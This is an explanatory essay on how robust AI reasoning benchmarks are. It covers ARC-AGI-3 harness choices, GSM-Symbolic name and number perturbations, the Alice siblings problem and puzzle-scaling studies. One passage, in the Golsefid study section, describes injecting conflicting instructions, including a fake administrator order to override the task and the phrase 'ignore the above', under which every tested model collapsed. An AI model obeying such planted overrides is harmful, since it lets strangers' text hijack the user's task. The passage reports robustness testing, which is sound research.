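A harness can also contain strategies for a particular kind of game, in which case part of the score reflects the work of the person who wrote it. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then tested them on all the public games. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with and without the same harness.

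The model's 97.1% score shows that it could read the grids and send valid moves, so problems with those tasks don't explain its earlier failure on TR87. The foundation also concludes that success with a hand-made harness on games its designers have seen does not carry over to unseen games. Neither of the two games was among the three that the researchers had worked from (ls20, ft09 and vc33), although The Decoder, in line with the foundation's conclusion, describes one as known and the other as unfamiliar. It is safer to conclude that the harness's strategies suited some games and not others, and that its designers could not count on them in a new game.

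OpenAI objected to how the official harness handled the model's memory. When its staff investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's low score, they found that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

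OpenAI then ran the model with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, compaction, summarises the older part of a long record instead of deleting it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model generated about a sixth as much text. Zeng, Wang and colleagues make clear in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the 7.8% from July is a score on the semi-private games, so it is not the baseline for the 38.3%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5 earned that score on the semi-private games, which are harder.

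In his reply, reported by The Decoder, Chollet rules out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He allows general settings that every customer can use and that the developer did not create for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledges that companies will then use different settings, which could make comparisons between their models less fair, but he considers this acceptable if they clearly report the settings and the cost.

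This is a reasonable place to draw the line. A person playing one of these games remembers their reasoning from the previous move, and deleting a model's reasoning hinders it in a way that has little to do with finding rules. OpenAI was explaining away a poor result for its own product, so its experiment alone would deserve some caution, but ARC Prize later found a large effect of the same kind in its own tests of GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward only the notes that a model saves, while its Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long records. ARC Prize ran both on the semi-private games, with several settings for how much the model reasons.

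| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 points |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 points |

The best-known figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. At equal effort the gap is 36 to 60 points, and it is widest where the model reasons least. Astra did about equally well at every effort level in the table when its reasoning was preserved. Without preserved reasoning, extra effort on each turn made up for part of the loss. The foundation also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

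Both columns are valid results for the same model on the same games. The Standard figure is better for comparing the model with those from other companies, while the Provider Adapter figure is closer to what a customer with those settings would get. If a researcher testing robustness changed a puzzle's colours and the harness at the same time, accuracy might fall by 40 points because of the harness alone.

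Scores on the public games deserve much less weight. Zeng and colleagues report 99% with two Claude models and 95% with GPT-5.6 Sol, using a harness in which the model writes each game's mechanics as a program and tests the program against what happens in the game. When a game scored below 80, they reran it with another model or a higher effort setting and kept the better result, which can only raise the total. The foundation has not verified these results. It leaves public-set scores off its official leaderboard because it has shown that a program can score 100% on the public games by replaying recorded human moves.

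### Errors in 160 recorded games

A score alone cannot show whether a model understood a game. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 recorded runs by these two models, along with the reasoning they wrote at each step. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% on the semi-private games and Opus 4.7 had scored 0.18%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes the findings.

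The models often identified what an action did but failed to connect it with anything else. In one game, Opus 4.7 had learned by the fourth step that one action rotates a container, and by the sixth that another pours paint. But it never inferred that it had to rotate the container the right way before pouring.

The models also mistook unknown games for familiar ones, including Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong. GPT-5.5 mistook ls20, a game about combinations of keys, for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. It suggested that "the central object might be the ball" and used its moves on mechanics that ls20 did not have. The model applied a rule from its training data instead of learning from the screen.

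The third kind of error bears most directly on changed parameters, because the model solved one level and then failed on the next. In the game ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while acting on the theory that a click teleports the character. The game is about matching shapes and pushing them, but the first level was simple enough to finish with the wrong theory. A benchmark with one level per game would have counted the task as solved. The model treated its success as proof of the theory, kept using it in the second level and never recovered.

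Some of these errors may have come from the harness. If the software deleted the models' reasoning after each move, as OpenAI found with GPT-5.6 Sol, that could help explain why GPT-5.5 kept cycling through theories without settling on one. The runs also predate the high scores. In the September tests, the foundation saw Astra write down the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules and invent its own shorthand to track them, so the two older models' errors may be poor evidence about Astra. Still, what happened in ka59 shows that a model can pass a test instance with a false rule that fails as soon as the layout changes, however common that is in newer models.

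### Opus 5 on a different set of games

If a model improves on ARC-AGI-3 because it has become better at handling unfamiliar games, it should improve on other unfamiliar games too. One way to check this is Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Anthropic's own Fable 5. But on ARC-AGI-3, Opus 5 was well ahead of Anthropic's Fable-class models, which scored around 20%. It also gained far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3.

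Results on two of the Witness games are consistent with the suspicion that Opus 5 had been trained on the genre. In a puzzle with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making its first move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning said one would expect this pattern from training on genre-specific data, but Witness cannot show what Anthropic trained on. The Decoder adds that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3 and its format became public. A preview with three public games had already given developers some idea of the format in July 2025.

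Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation objected that two games prove little, because the puzzle with common mechanics may not test novelty and the poor result on the unusual one could be an isolated regression. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, despite scoring far lower overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 improved across Witness as a whole, but by much less than on ARC-AGI-3. He expects developers to train hardest for the best-known benchmark first and cover a wider range of puzzles later, as happened with programming benchmarks.

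The scoring formula may account for part of the difference. ARC-AGI-3 squares efficiency, so a model that goes from twice the human number of actions to the same number quadruples its level score, from 25% to 100%. A benchmark that counted only completed levels would show no gain, so the sizes of gains on different scales cannot be compared directly. The change in ranking is more informative, since Opus 5 had a clear lead over Fable 5 on ARC-AGI-3 and none on Witness. This is some evidence that part of the lead came from skill at games like those in ARC-AGI-3, but it comes from one small comparison and depends on a benchmark that outsiders cannot inspect.

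### One setting for each rule

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 test most rules at a single setting, so even a perfect held-out score from a model that had never practised the format would show little about how well it handles changed parameters. If *p*(*f*, *s*) is the probability that a model solves an instance of task family *f* at setting *s*, the score estimates the average of *p*(*f*, *s₀*) over many families, where *s₀* is the setting the designers chose. The robustness gap also depends on *p*(*f*, *s₁*), the probability at a changed setting, which the score does not measure.

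The designers chose the settings by hand so that people could see the rule. A model that fails on crowded grids or unusual colour combinations might therefore lose few points. If the designers had drawn each setting at random from a wide range, a high average would at least imply that a model copes with most settings of most families.

ARC-AGI-3 goes a little further, because a player must apply what it learned on one level to the next. Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, completing nearly every level of 55 games, so its understanding of the rules held across many changes of layout. That is stronger evidence of stability than a single correct grid. The false theory that Opus 4.7 formed in ka59 would have failed such a test.

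But the levels don't change one thing at a time. A later level may have a different layout, a longer solution and a new mechanic, so if a model fails there, the score doesn't show which of them was responsible. The designers also avoided games that would have isolated one change. They considered it bad design to take a single mechanic and only scale up its size or difficulty. They also judged two games too similar when one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs.

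As with the grid tasks, this protects the test against practice on near-copies, but it also removes most of the cases in which a single parameter changes while everything else stays the same. After such a high score, it is natural to guess that a model that solved a game with 16 colours on a 64 by 64 grid could solve it again with the colours swapped, but checking this would require running the game with that change.

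## Experiments that change names, numbers and wording but keep the problem

Researchers who test models on school arithmetic deliberately make near-copies of problems, whereas ARC's designers removed near-copies of their puzzles. The researchers change the names or numbers in a word problem and check whether models do as well on the copy as on the original. The method of solution stays the same, and models have seen such methods many times in training, so an unfamiliar rule is unlikely to explain a failure here, though it could explain one on ARC.

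### From a word problem to a template

The best-known experiment of this kind is Apple's *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2025), which turned 100 problems from the test set of GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems, into templates. In one problem, Sophie gets out 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. She then buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 62 toys, and the question is how many balls were in the tube. The answer is 62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14.

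The template replaces Sophie, her nephew and the numbers with variables. The answer is now

total − (x + y + z),

where x, y and z each lie between 5 and 100, the total between 100 and 500, and the answer between 85 and 200. A program picks values that satisfy these conditions and writes out the new problem. Mirzadeh and colleagues generated 50 instances of each template, or 5,000 problems, which gave them fifty versions of the same 100-question test. They read ten instances of every template and looked again at any problem that fewer than two models had solved.

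The experiment covered 25 models. Most were small open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and the rest were OpenAI models from 2024. Each prompt included eight worked examples and asked the model to think step by step. The models are all old now, so their scores are useful mainly for what they show about the method.

For six of the models, the paper compares the effects of new names, new numbers and both together.

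| Model | Original 100 | New names | New numbers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 87.0% | 88.6% | 83.1% | 79.1% |
| Phi-3-medium | 89.0% | 91.8% | 89.0% | 82.5% |
| Phi-3-small | 89.0% | 88.4% | 83.7% | 83.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 89.1% | 84.9% | 82.1% |
| Mathstral-7B | 80.0% | 81.0% | 77.3% | 74.0% |
| Llama3-8B | 74.0% | 75.6% | 75.5% | 74.6% |

New names did not noticeably lower scores, and five of the six models scored slightly higher with them. New numbers lowered the scores of four models, and changing both names and numbers lowered the score of every model except Llama3-8B. GPT-4o, which is not in the table, scored 95.0% on the originals and 94.9% with both changes.

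o1-mini scored 94.5% on the new problems, up from 93.0% on the 100 originals, and the instruction-tuned Llama3-8B also improved slightly. Mirzadeh and colleagues state that every model did worse on the new problems, but they compare the new scores with scores on the full GSM8K test set of 1,319 problems. That comparison is less fair because most of those problems have no counterpart among the templates.

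The researchers also made the problems longer. In one, the solver must find the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. A harder version adds another price cut after 25 minutes, and the hardest also gives a discount on bills above $10. On problems with two added clauses, Gemma2-9B's accuracy fell from 79.1% to 41.8% and GPT-4o's from 94.9% to 88.0%, while o1-preview's stayed at about 94%. These additions change the problem itself, since the solver has more to work out.

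The researchers hypothesised from these results that current models could not do genuine logical reasoning and instead reproduced reasoning steps from their training data. Their paper attracted wide attention, and several other researchers then rechecked its numbers.

### Sampling error and larger numbers

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested their results for statistical significance, but they treated the score on the original problems as exact, even though it came from only 100 questions. GPT-4o mini, for example, fell from 95.0% to 91.7%, a highly significant drop under their test. The standard error of a 95% score on 100 questions is about 2.2 points, so a gap of 3.3 points could easily be due to chance.

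Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) made this objection in an ICLR post, *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*. When they allowed for chance in both scores, 21 of the 25 models showed no significant difference. Of the other four, three did worse on the new problems and one did better.

Two of those four results are doubtful. For each of five models, Apple's table gives the base and instruction-tuned versions the same score and spread on the new problems, which looks like a copying error. The apparent drop in Gemma-7B's score from 50.0% to 25.6% and the apparent rise in base Llama3-8B's from 61.0% to 74.6% both depend on these repeated figures.

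Ivanova and colleagues also questioned the alarm over how much scores varied among the fifty versions of the test. Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart. But if a model had an independent 79.1% chance of solving each problem, its scores on different 100-question tests would have a standard deviation of about 4 points. Gemma2-9B's scores had a standard deviation of 3.0, which is less than chance alone would produce under that simple assumption.

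Their test had a weakness of its own, because it ignored the pairing between each new problem and its original. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 of the open models again and fitted

log-odds(correct) = a + b × variant + u(template).

Here *variant* is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a new one, and u(template) lets each template have its own difficulty. If b is negative, new versions are harder than their originals. The researchers repeated the calculation 2,000 times with resampled templates to see how stable b was. They found a significant change in eight of the 20 models, before correcting for the number of models tested. This is more than Ivanova and colleagues found, but most models still did not decline significantly.

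The new problems also tended to contain larger numbers. Sophie's template cannot even reproduce her original problem, because it requires an answer of at least 85 and the original answer is 14. Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted a slight widening of the ranges because they needed enough different instances, and they argued that the models could handle the arithmetic. To measure the change, Długosz and colleagues added up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers written as digits in each problem:

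γ = Σ log₁₀(n).

For Sophie's original numbers (31, 8, 9 and 62), γ is about 5.1. For an invented instance that fits the template, with 64 blocks, 37 animals, 52 rings and 298 toys in total, it is about 7.6. Across the whole dataset, the shift towards larger numbers was modest but far too consistent to be due to chance. When the researchers added γ to their statistical model, the difference between the original and new versions was no longer statistically significant for four of the eight affected models.

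Larger numbers probably explain some of the losses, but not all of them. For Phi-3.5-mini, Ivanova and colleagues estimated that the ranges in Sophie's template would lower the chance of getting all the arithmetic right by 4.5 points compared with more natural ranges. The model's actual loss over all templates was 5.9 points. But one template is weak evidence about the other 99, and Gemma2-9B's written working suggests that arithmetic errors explain less of its loss. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that 98.9% of the equations it wrote were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new problems. In a problem with four calculations, that difference would lower accuracy by only about 2 points, but the model lost 7.9.

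To separate arithmetic errors from failures to understand the problem, Długosz and colleagues changed how the models wrote their answers. When phi-2 wrote a short program and left the calculation to a computer, its loss on new versions was no longer significant. Listing the given quantities under a heading before solving the problem had the same effect for gemma-2b, which suggests that it had been matching numbers to the wrong objects. Five of the eight models showed no significant loss under any of the four alternative formats. Some of the apparent fragility therefore depended on combining new numbers with one particular prompt.

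### Irrelevant clauses and ambiguous ones

Apple got its most striking result by adding a statement that should not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. The added statement is that five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

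GPT-4o scored 95.2% on the full GSM8K test but 63.1% on problems with a distracting statement. o1-preview fell from 94.9% to 77.4%, and Phi-3-mini lost 65.7 points. Ivanova and colleagues found the losses statistically significant for every model. Worked examples did not reliably help. When Phi-3-medium saw eight solutions to other versions of the same problem without the distracting statement, its score rose only from 29.4% to 30.2%.

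It is less clear that the models were wrong to use the extra information. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), an informal replication on the forum LessWrong, tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its altered problems, so Opus 4.6 wrote new distracting statements, 945 of which were usable. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of these to be truly irrelevant. For example, it accepted a bulk discount that required a larger purchase than the one in the problem, but rejected a statement that three of a player's baskets were actually worth two points instead of three, because that could change the player's total.

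Accuracy fell about as far on all 945 statements as it did in Apple's experiment, but by no more than 2 points on the 117 accepted ones. None of those smaller drops was distinguishable from zero. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o also lost almost nothing, so the effect disappeared more because the questions were better than because the models were.

The filtering may have made the test too easy. A language model chose which statements to keep, and it may have rejected those that confuse language models. A second check with Claude Opus accepted 36% of the statements and again showed no detectable drop, but Claude Opus is also a language model. With 117 problems, the standard error of a 95% score is about 2 points, so the experiment rules out a loss of 30 points but not one of 3. Neither study reports how people answer such questions, which would most directly show whether the questions are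 ambiguous.

Some of the original errors were mistakes on any reading of the problem. In one problem, the task is to work out what Liam should pay for school supplies at today's prices, with the added detail that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct answer is $291, but o1-preview applied last year's prices and answered $261.90. Apple's result shows that 2024 models could be misled by irrelevant facts, but the size of the drop is probably due in large part to the wording of the problems.

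### The number of sisters Alice's brother has

Failures on a much shorter problem are harder to blame on large numbers or awkward wording. The problem is "Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have?" He has M + 1, because Alice is his sister too. If Alice has three brothers and six sisters, the answer is seven.

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, made four versions of this problem with different values of N and M, none above 7. They gave each model every version at least 30 times with each type of prompt. GPT-4 answered one version correctly almost every time and another almost never, whether the prompt told it to think carefully or to give only the number.

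GPT-4o had the highest average over the four versions, at 59%, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 51% and GPT-4 at 48%. Most other models stayed below 40%, and several never gave a correct answer. GPT-4 answered each version 60 times, so sampling error cannot explain a swing from almost 0% to almost 100%. But these are repeated answers to only four questions, so they are much weaker evidence about its average over every possible N and M.

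To rule out simpler explanations, the researchers kept the opening sentence and changed the question in three ways.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How many brothers does Alice's sister have? | N |
| How many siblings does Alice have? | N + M |
| How many girls are there in total? | M + 1 |

Models that failed on the original problem did well on all three controls, and the swings mostly disappeared. The question about girls has the same answer as the original, so the models could evidently read the numbers, work out that Alice is a girl and add one. The original also requires looking at the family from the brother's position. The controls don't explain why models manage that step with some numbers and fail with others. Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that the models did not recognise the same structure in each version.

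A model can also appear to have overcome the weakness because it has seen the problem in training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, a month after the Alice problem became public, solved nearly every version of it. It also did well when Bob replaced Alice, but badly on an unpublished variant that mentions both. The researchers suspected that the original problem had leaked into Claude's training data. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on instances of the original to show that a leak could produce this pattern. Llama's accuracy rose from near zero to near 100% on most versions of the original, but stayed low on the variant with both names. This makes a leak plausible but does not prove that one occurred, and a month would have left little time for it.

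The researchers therefore tested reasoning models on newer variants. One variant replaces brothers and sisters with male and female friends. Over six versions of it, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 58.8% and o1-mini 52.9%. Both did far better than conventional models of similar or larger size, but their accuracy still varied widely from version to version. OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-preview did better, averaging above 70% over three variants, and their accuracy varied only slightly. The researchers could not rule out that these two models had trained on similar problems.

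A model can score high on a hard benchmark and still fail a much simpler problem. On MATH-500, a set of much harder mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on the larger model's reasoning) scored 94.3%, but it scored only 0.3% on the problem about friends. Another model of the same size, s1.1-32B, scored lower on MATH-500, at 89.0%, but solved the friends problem 69.8% of the time. MATH-500 isn't an abstract reasoning benchmark, however, and one family of puzzles is a narrow test of robustness. Nezhurina and colleagues name the lack of variety in their problems as a key limitation.

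### Wording, noise and conflicting instructions

Most of these experiments apply a change at a single strength, but *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, August 2026) increased the strength step by step. It began with the same 100 original problems as GSM-Symbolic. A language model wrote 5,673 altered versions of them, and automatic checks accepted 4,473.

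The study used seven kinds of change, each with five levels. Six kept the answer and all the original numbers, so the study tests wording and context and cannot show whether a model would still answer correctly if the numbers changed. The seventh made the question unanswerable, and the correct response was to say so.

For most kinds of change, Golsefid set the level by how much of the text had changed:

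severity = 1 − 2M/T,

where M is the number of matching characters and T is the combined length of the two texts. If a problem of 200 characters gains 100 characters of padding and otherwise stays the same, its severity is 1 − 400/500 = 0.2. This is easy to reproduce, but it measures how different the text looks and not how hard it has become. A single misleading word could matter more than a paragraph of padding.

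A model's collapse point is the lowest level at which its accuracy falls below 80% of its accuracy on the unaltered problems. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 98.0% of the unaltered problems, so its threshold was 78.4%. Microsoft's small open model phi4-mini solved 72.3%, so its threshold was 57.8%. o4-mini could therefore collapse and still be more accurate than phi4-mini was on the unaltered problems.

| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | phi4-mini |
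|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | none | none | none | none |
| Formatting | none | none | none | none |
| Misspellings and other noise | none | none | none | level 2 |
| Irrelevant sentences | none | none | level 1 | none |
| Padding on the same topic | none | none | level 3 | none |
| Conflicting instructions | level 5 | level 5 | level 2 | level 4 |
| Unanswerable question | level 3 | level 3 | level 3 | level 5 |

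No model's accuracy collapsed when problems were paraphrased or reformatted. The two stronger models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, also withstood spelling mistakes, irrelevant sentences and padding. Even when Golsefid gave more weight to the most heavily altered problems, o4-mini scored at least 96% on each of these five kinds of change. Golsefid cites earlier work that found much greater sensitivity, a 2024 study by Sclar and colleagues in which changing the formatting alone shifted accuracy on a single task by up to 76 points.

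The performance of all four models collapsed when the problem came with contradictory instructions, which ranged from a gentle suggestion to use the wrong operation to an order to override the task, supposedly from an administrator. This is a serious weakness in a system that handles text from strangers, but it is poor evidence about arithmetic, because a model that obeys the order may still be able to solve the problem. Scoring the test also requires deciding which instruction the model should follow, and users who write "ignore the above" often want the model to do so.

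The unanswerable questions changed what counted as a correct response, so they do not measure surface robustness either. When essential information was missing, the models pointed this out 92% to 95% of the time. The three commercial models pointed out impossible premises only 7% or 8% of the time and otherwise tended to calculate an answer. The prompt may have encouraged this by asking for a final number. GPT-4o mini graded these responses, including its own, and Golsefid recommends checking a sample of such grades against human judgements.

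None of the four models was among the strongest when the study appeared, a month after the release of Claude Opus 5. o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash dated from 2025. The results are best read as a minimum for what current leading models can withstand.

### Which models remain fragile

On school arithmetic, rewording and reformatting now have little effect on the stronger models, and new names did little harm even in 2024. GPT-4o scored about the same when both names and numbers changed. The informal replication found that adding clearly irrelevant statements caused no detectable loss of accuracy in Opus 4.6 or Haiku 4.5. It describes the underlying arithmetic problems as saturated (the models solve nearly all of them).

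In *AbstRaL* (Gao, Bosselut and colleagues, 2025), small models with half a billion to 8 billion parameters lost accuracy when numbers changed and lost more when the problem contained a distracting condition. The researchers then trained the models to write the solution with symbols in place of the numbers, and left the final calculation to an equation solver. This nearly removed the loss from changed numbers and reduced the loss from distracting conditions. A small model in a phone or a company's own software may therefore fail on changes that a leading model handles easily.

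The Alice problem is also a reason for caution about reasoning models. The accuracy of the open ones still varied widely when only the numbers changed, and the more stable results came from models whose training data outsiders could not inspect. The study did not include the leading models of late 2026, so it does not show whether they share the weakness. None of these experiments compared models' ARC scores with how much their accuracy fell when names or numbers changed, so they cannot show whether a higher ARC score predicts a smaller drop.

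Grade-school problems are also becoming too easy to reveal small differences. If a model solves nearly every version, there is almost no gap to measure, though the model may be less steady on problems closer to its limits. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses harder material and, as Golsefid describes it, compares simple and hard changes to competition problems. Because it tests only two strengths of change, it can show that a model does worse on the harder versions, but not where between the two its accuracy begins to fall.

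## Experiments that make the same puzzle larger, longer or noisier

A larger version of a puzzle usually has the same rule but takes more work to solve, so a model's accuracy can fall even when it has inferred the rule correctly. Changing a name or a colour doesn't add work, so a drop in accuracy after that kind of change is easier to interpret.

### How small errors add up

Suppose that a model gets each step of a task right with probability *p*, that its errors are independent, and that a single error spoils the answer. Its chance of completing *t* steps is then

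*p*ᵗ.

A model that is 99.9% accurate at each step, however long the puzzle, completes 100 steps about 90% of the time but 1,000 steps only about 37% of the time.

This matters for ARC because one wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. In the invented puzzle "recolour the tallest bar", a model that always finds the right bar but miscopies one cell in a thousand would solve about 90% of 10 by 10 grids but only 54% of 25 by 25 grids. The gap would come entirely from copying errors.

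The formula also gives the task length *H* at which the success rate falls to *s*:

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*.

A model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% accuracy, that rises to about 693 steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that a gain of less than one percentage point, which would hardly show on a short test, can therefore make a model reliable on much longer tasks.

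One experiment used a task that needs no planning. The model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with integers from −99 to 99, then got one word per turn and had to keep a running total. Qwen3-32B, answering without reasoning first, was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors. Reasoning models lasted far longer. When given all the words at once, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 of them with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120.

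The models' accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on, so the assumption of a constant error rate was wrong. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of each model's earlier answers. With a fully correct record, the largest models without reasoning were nearly perfect at turn 100. The models made more new errors as the researchers inserted more errors into the record. Reasoning versions of Qwen3 did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

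Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that a constant, independent error rate fits the data poorly. They propose that small errors build up in a model's attention, the mechanism that selects which parts of the text matter for the next step, and that the answer goes wrong once the total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable quantities, a noise level *r* and the number of directions *q* in which an error can plausibly go. For *q* = 2 it reduces to

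accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(*rc*²)),

where *c* is the length of the task. Suppose that a model has 90% accuracy at 100 steps. This formula then predicts 99.99% at 50 steps and about 2% at 1,000, while a constant error rate would give 95% and 35%. Accuracy stays near perfect for a while and then drops steeply, so a sudden collapse at a certain size is not in itself a sign that the model has lost the rule.

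### Wider matrices, larger numbers and noise

In *I-RAVEN-X*, Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025) enlarged Raven-style matrices, which they wrote as text with numbers for each panel's shape, size and colour. They increased the number of panels per row from three to ten, and the number of possible values for each attribute from about ten to 100 or 1,000. The kinds of rule stay the same, but some take more work to apply. Under the arithmetic rule, for example, the last panel's value may be the sum of the two before it in a standard row, but of the nine before it in an enlarged row.

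The table gives the percentage of puzzles for which each model chose the right panel.

| Model | 3 panels, 10 values | 10 panels, 100 values | 10 panels, 1,000 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93.2% | 79.6% | 76.6% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 92.6% | 82.4% | 80.6% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 86.6% | 77.6% | 81.0% |
| Llama-3 70B | 85.0% | 73.0% | 74.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.6% | 84.0% | 82.8% |
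| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | 78.4% | 67.0% | 72.0% |

Scores on the standard matrices were a poor predictor of how much models would lose on the larger ones. GPT-4 had the highest score and lost the most, while DeepSeek-R1 started more than 12 points lower and lost nothing. Six rows are too few to establish a pattern, and the models were tested under different conditions. GPT-4 and Llama-3 got 21 prompts per puzzle, with separate questions about each attribute and a majority vote over seven answers, while the reasoning models got one prompt.

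Going from 100 to 1,000 values made little difference to most of these scores. The first enlargement lowered scores more, but it lengthened the rows and widened the range of values at the same time. Camposampiero and colleagues did not test long rows with ten values, so we can't tell from their results which change was responsible.

On the arithmetic rule alone, reported accuracy fell from 59.3% to 4.4% for the two conventional models and from 80.5% to 63.0% for the two main reasoning models. This comparison favors the reasoning models because, in the published examples of their prompts, they choose from eight panels in which each attribute takes only two values, so a random choice gets an arithmetic attribute right half the time. The conventional models appear to have had to produce the value without seeing the choices. A standard correction for guessing lowers the reasoning models' 80.5%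 and 63.0% to 61% and 26%. The reasoning models probably lost more than half of their ability to apply the arithmetic rule, although they still did better than the conventional models.

The researchers then added noise to the matrices with 1,000 values in two ways. One test gave each panel up to ten extra attributes with random values. Another blurred the true values, so that 917 might appear as 916 with probability 0.21, 917 with probability 0.53 and 918 with probability 0.26.

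| Noise | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 82.8% |
| Ten random attributes | 69.8% | 77.0% |
| Strongest blurring | 75.6% | 63.0% |
| Both | 17.0% | 23.2% |

With both kinds of noise, the models did little better than random guessing, which would give 12.5%. The puzzles were still solvable because the true value always had a probability above one half, so a solver could recover the original matrix by taking the most likely values and ignoring attributes that followed no rule. Each kind of noise did limited harm alone, so testing them only separately would have badly underestimated their combined effect.

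Noise also makes the text longer. Ten extra attributes raise the number of values in an incomplete matrix from 87 to 377, before any blurring. Camposampiero and colleagues leave open whether the models struggled with the longer prompts or with reasoning about probabilities. A limit on reasoning length may also have affected o3-mini, which used an average of 18,482 of its 25,000 allowed tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) with both kinds of noise. Some runs may have ended before it reached an answer, and the scoring program recorded the first panel as the answer whenever it found none. DeepSeek-R1 used only 7,147 tokens on average, so the limit is unlikely to explain its collapse.

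### The collapse in *The Illusion of Thinking*

In the best-known study of puzzle size, *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple chose four puzzles that they could enlarge without changing the rules.

- **Tower of Hanoi.** The solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With *N* discs, the shortest solution takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves.
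- **Checker Jumping.** Red and blue checkers on a line have to swap sides by sliding or jumping forward. With *N* of each colour, this takes (*N* + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing.** *N* actors and their *N* agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World.** The solver rearranges stacks of blocks by moving only the top ones.

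The main experiments compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with V3, its non-reasoning counterpart. Each model attempted every puzzle size 25 times, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A program checked each move, and a solution with any illegal move counted as wrong.

On small puzzles, the conventional models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but began to write less near the size at which their accuracy collapsed, although they usually had plenty of tokens left. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning.

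Two further results suggest that length alone did not cause the collapse. When the researchers put a method for solving Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out, the models still failed at about the same number of discs. In River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings, they typically made their first error around the fourth. A model with 99% accuracy per move would complete 11 moves about 90% of the time, so small slips are unlikely to explain that failure.

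The researchers got a similar result when they gave the model a method for solving Checker Jumping, but this result is weaker evidence about how well the model follows instructions. The method was a search that tries possible moves and backs up after a dead end, so the model still had to explore many wrong paths.

### Output limits and impossible crossings

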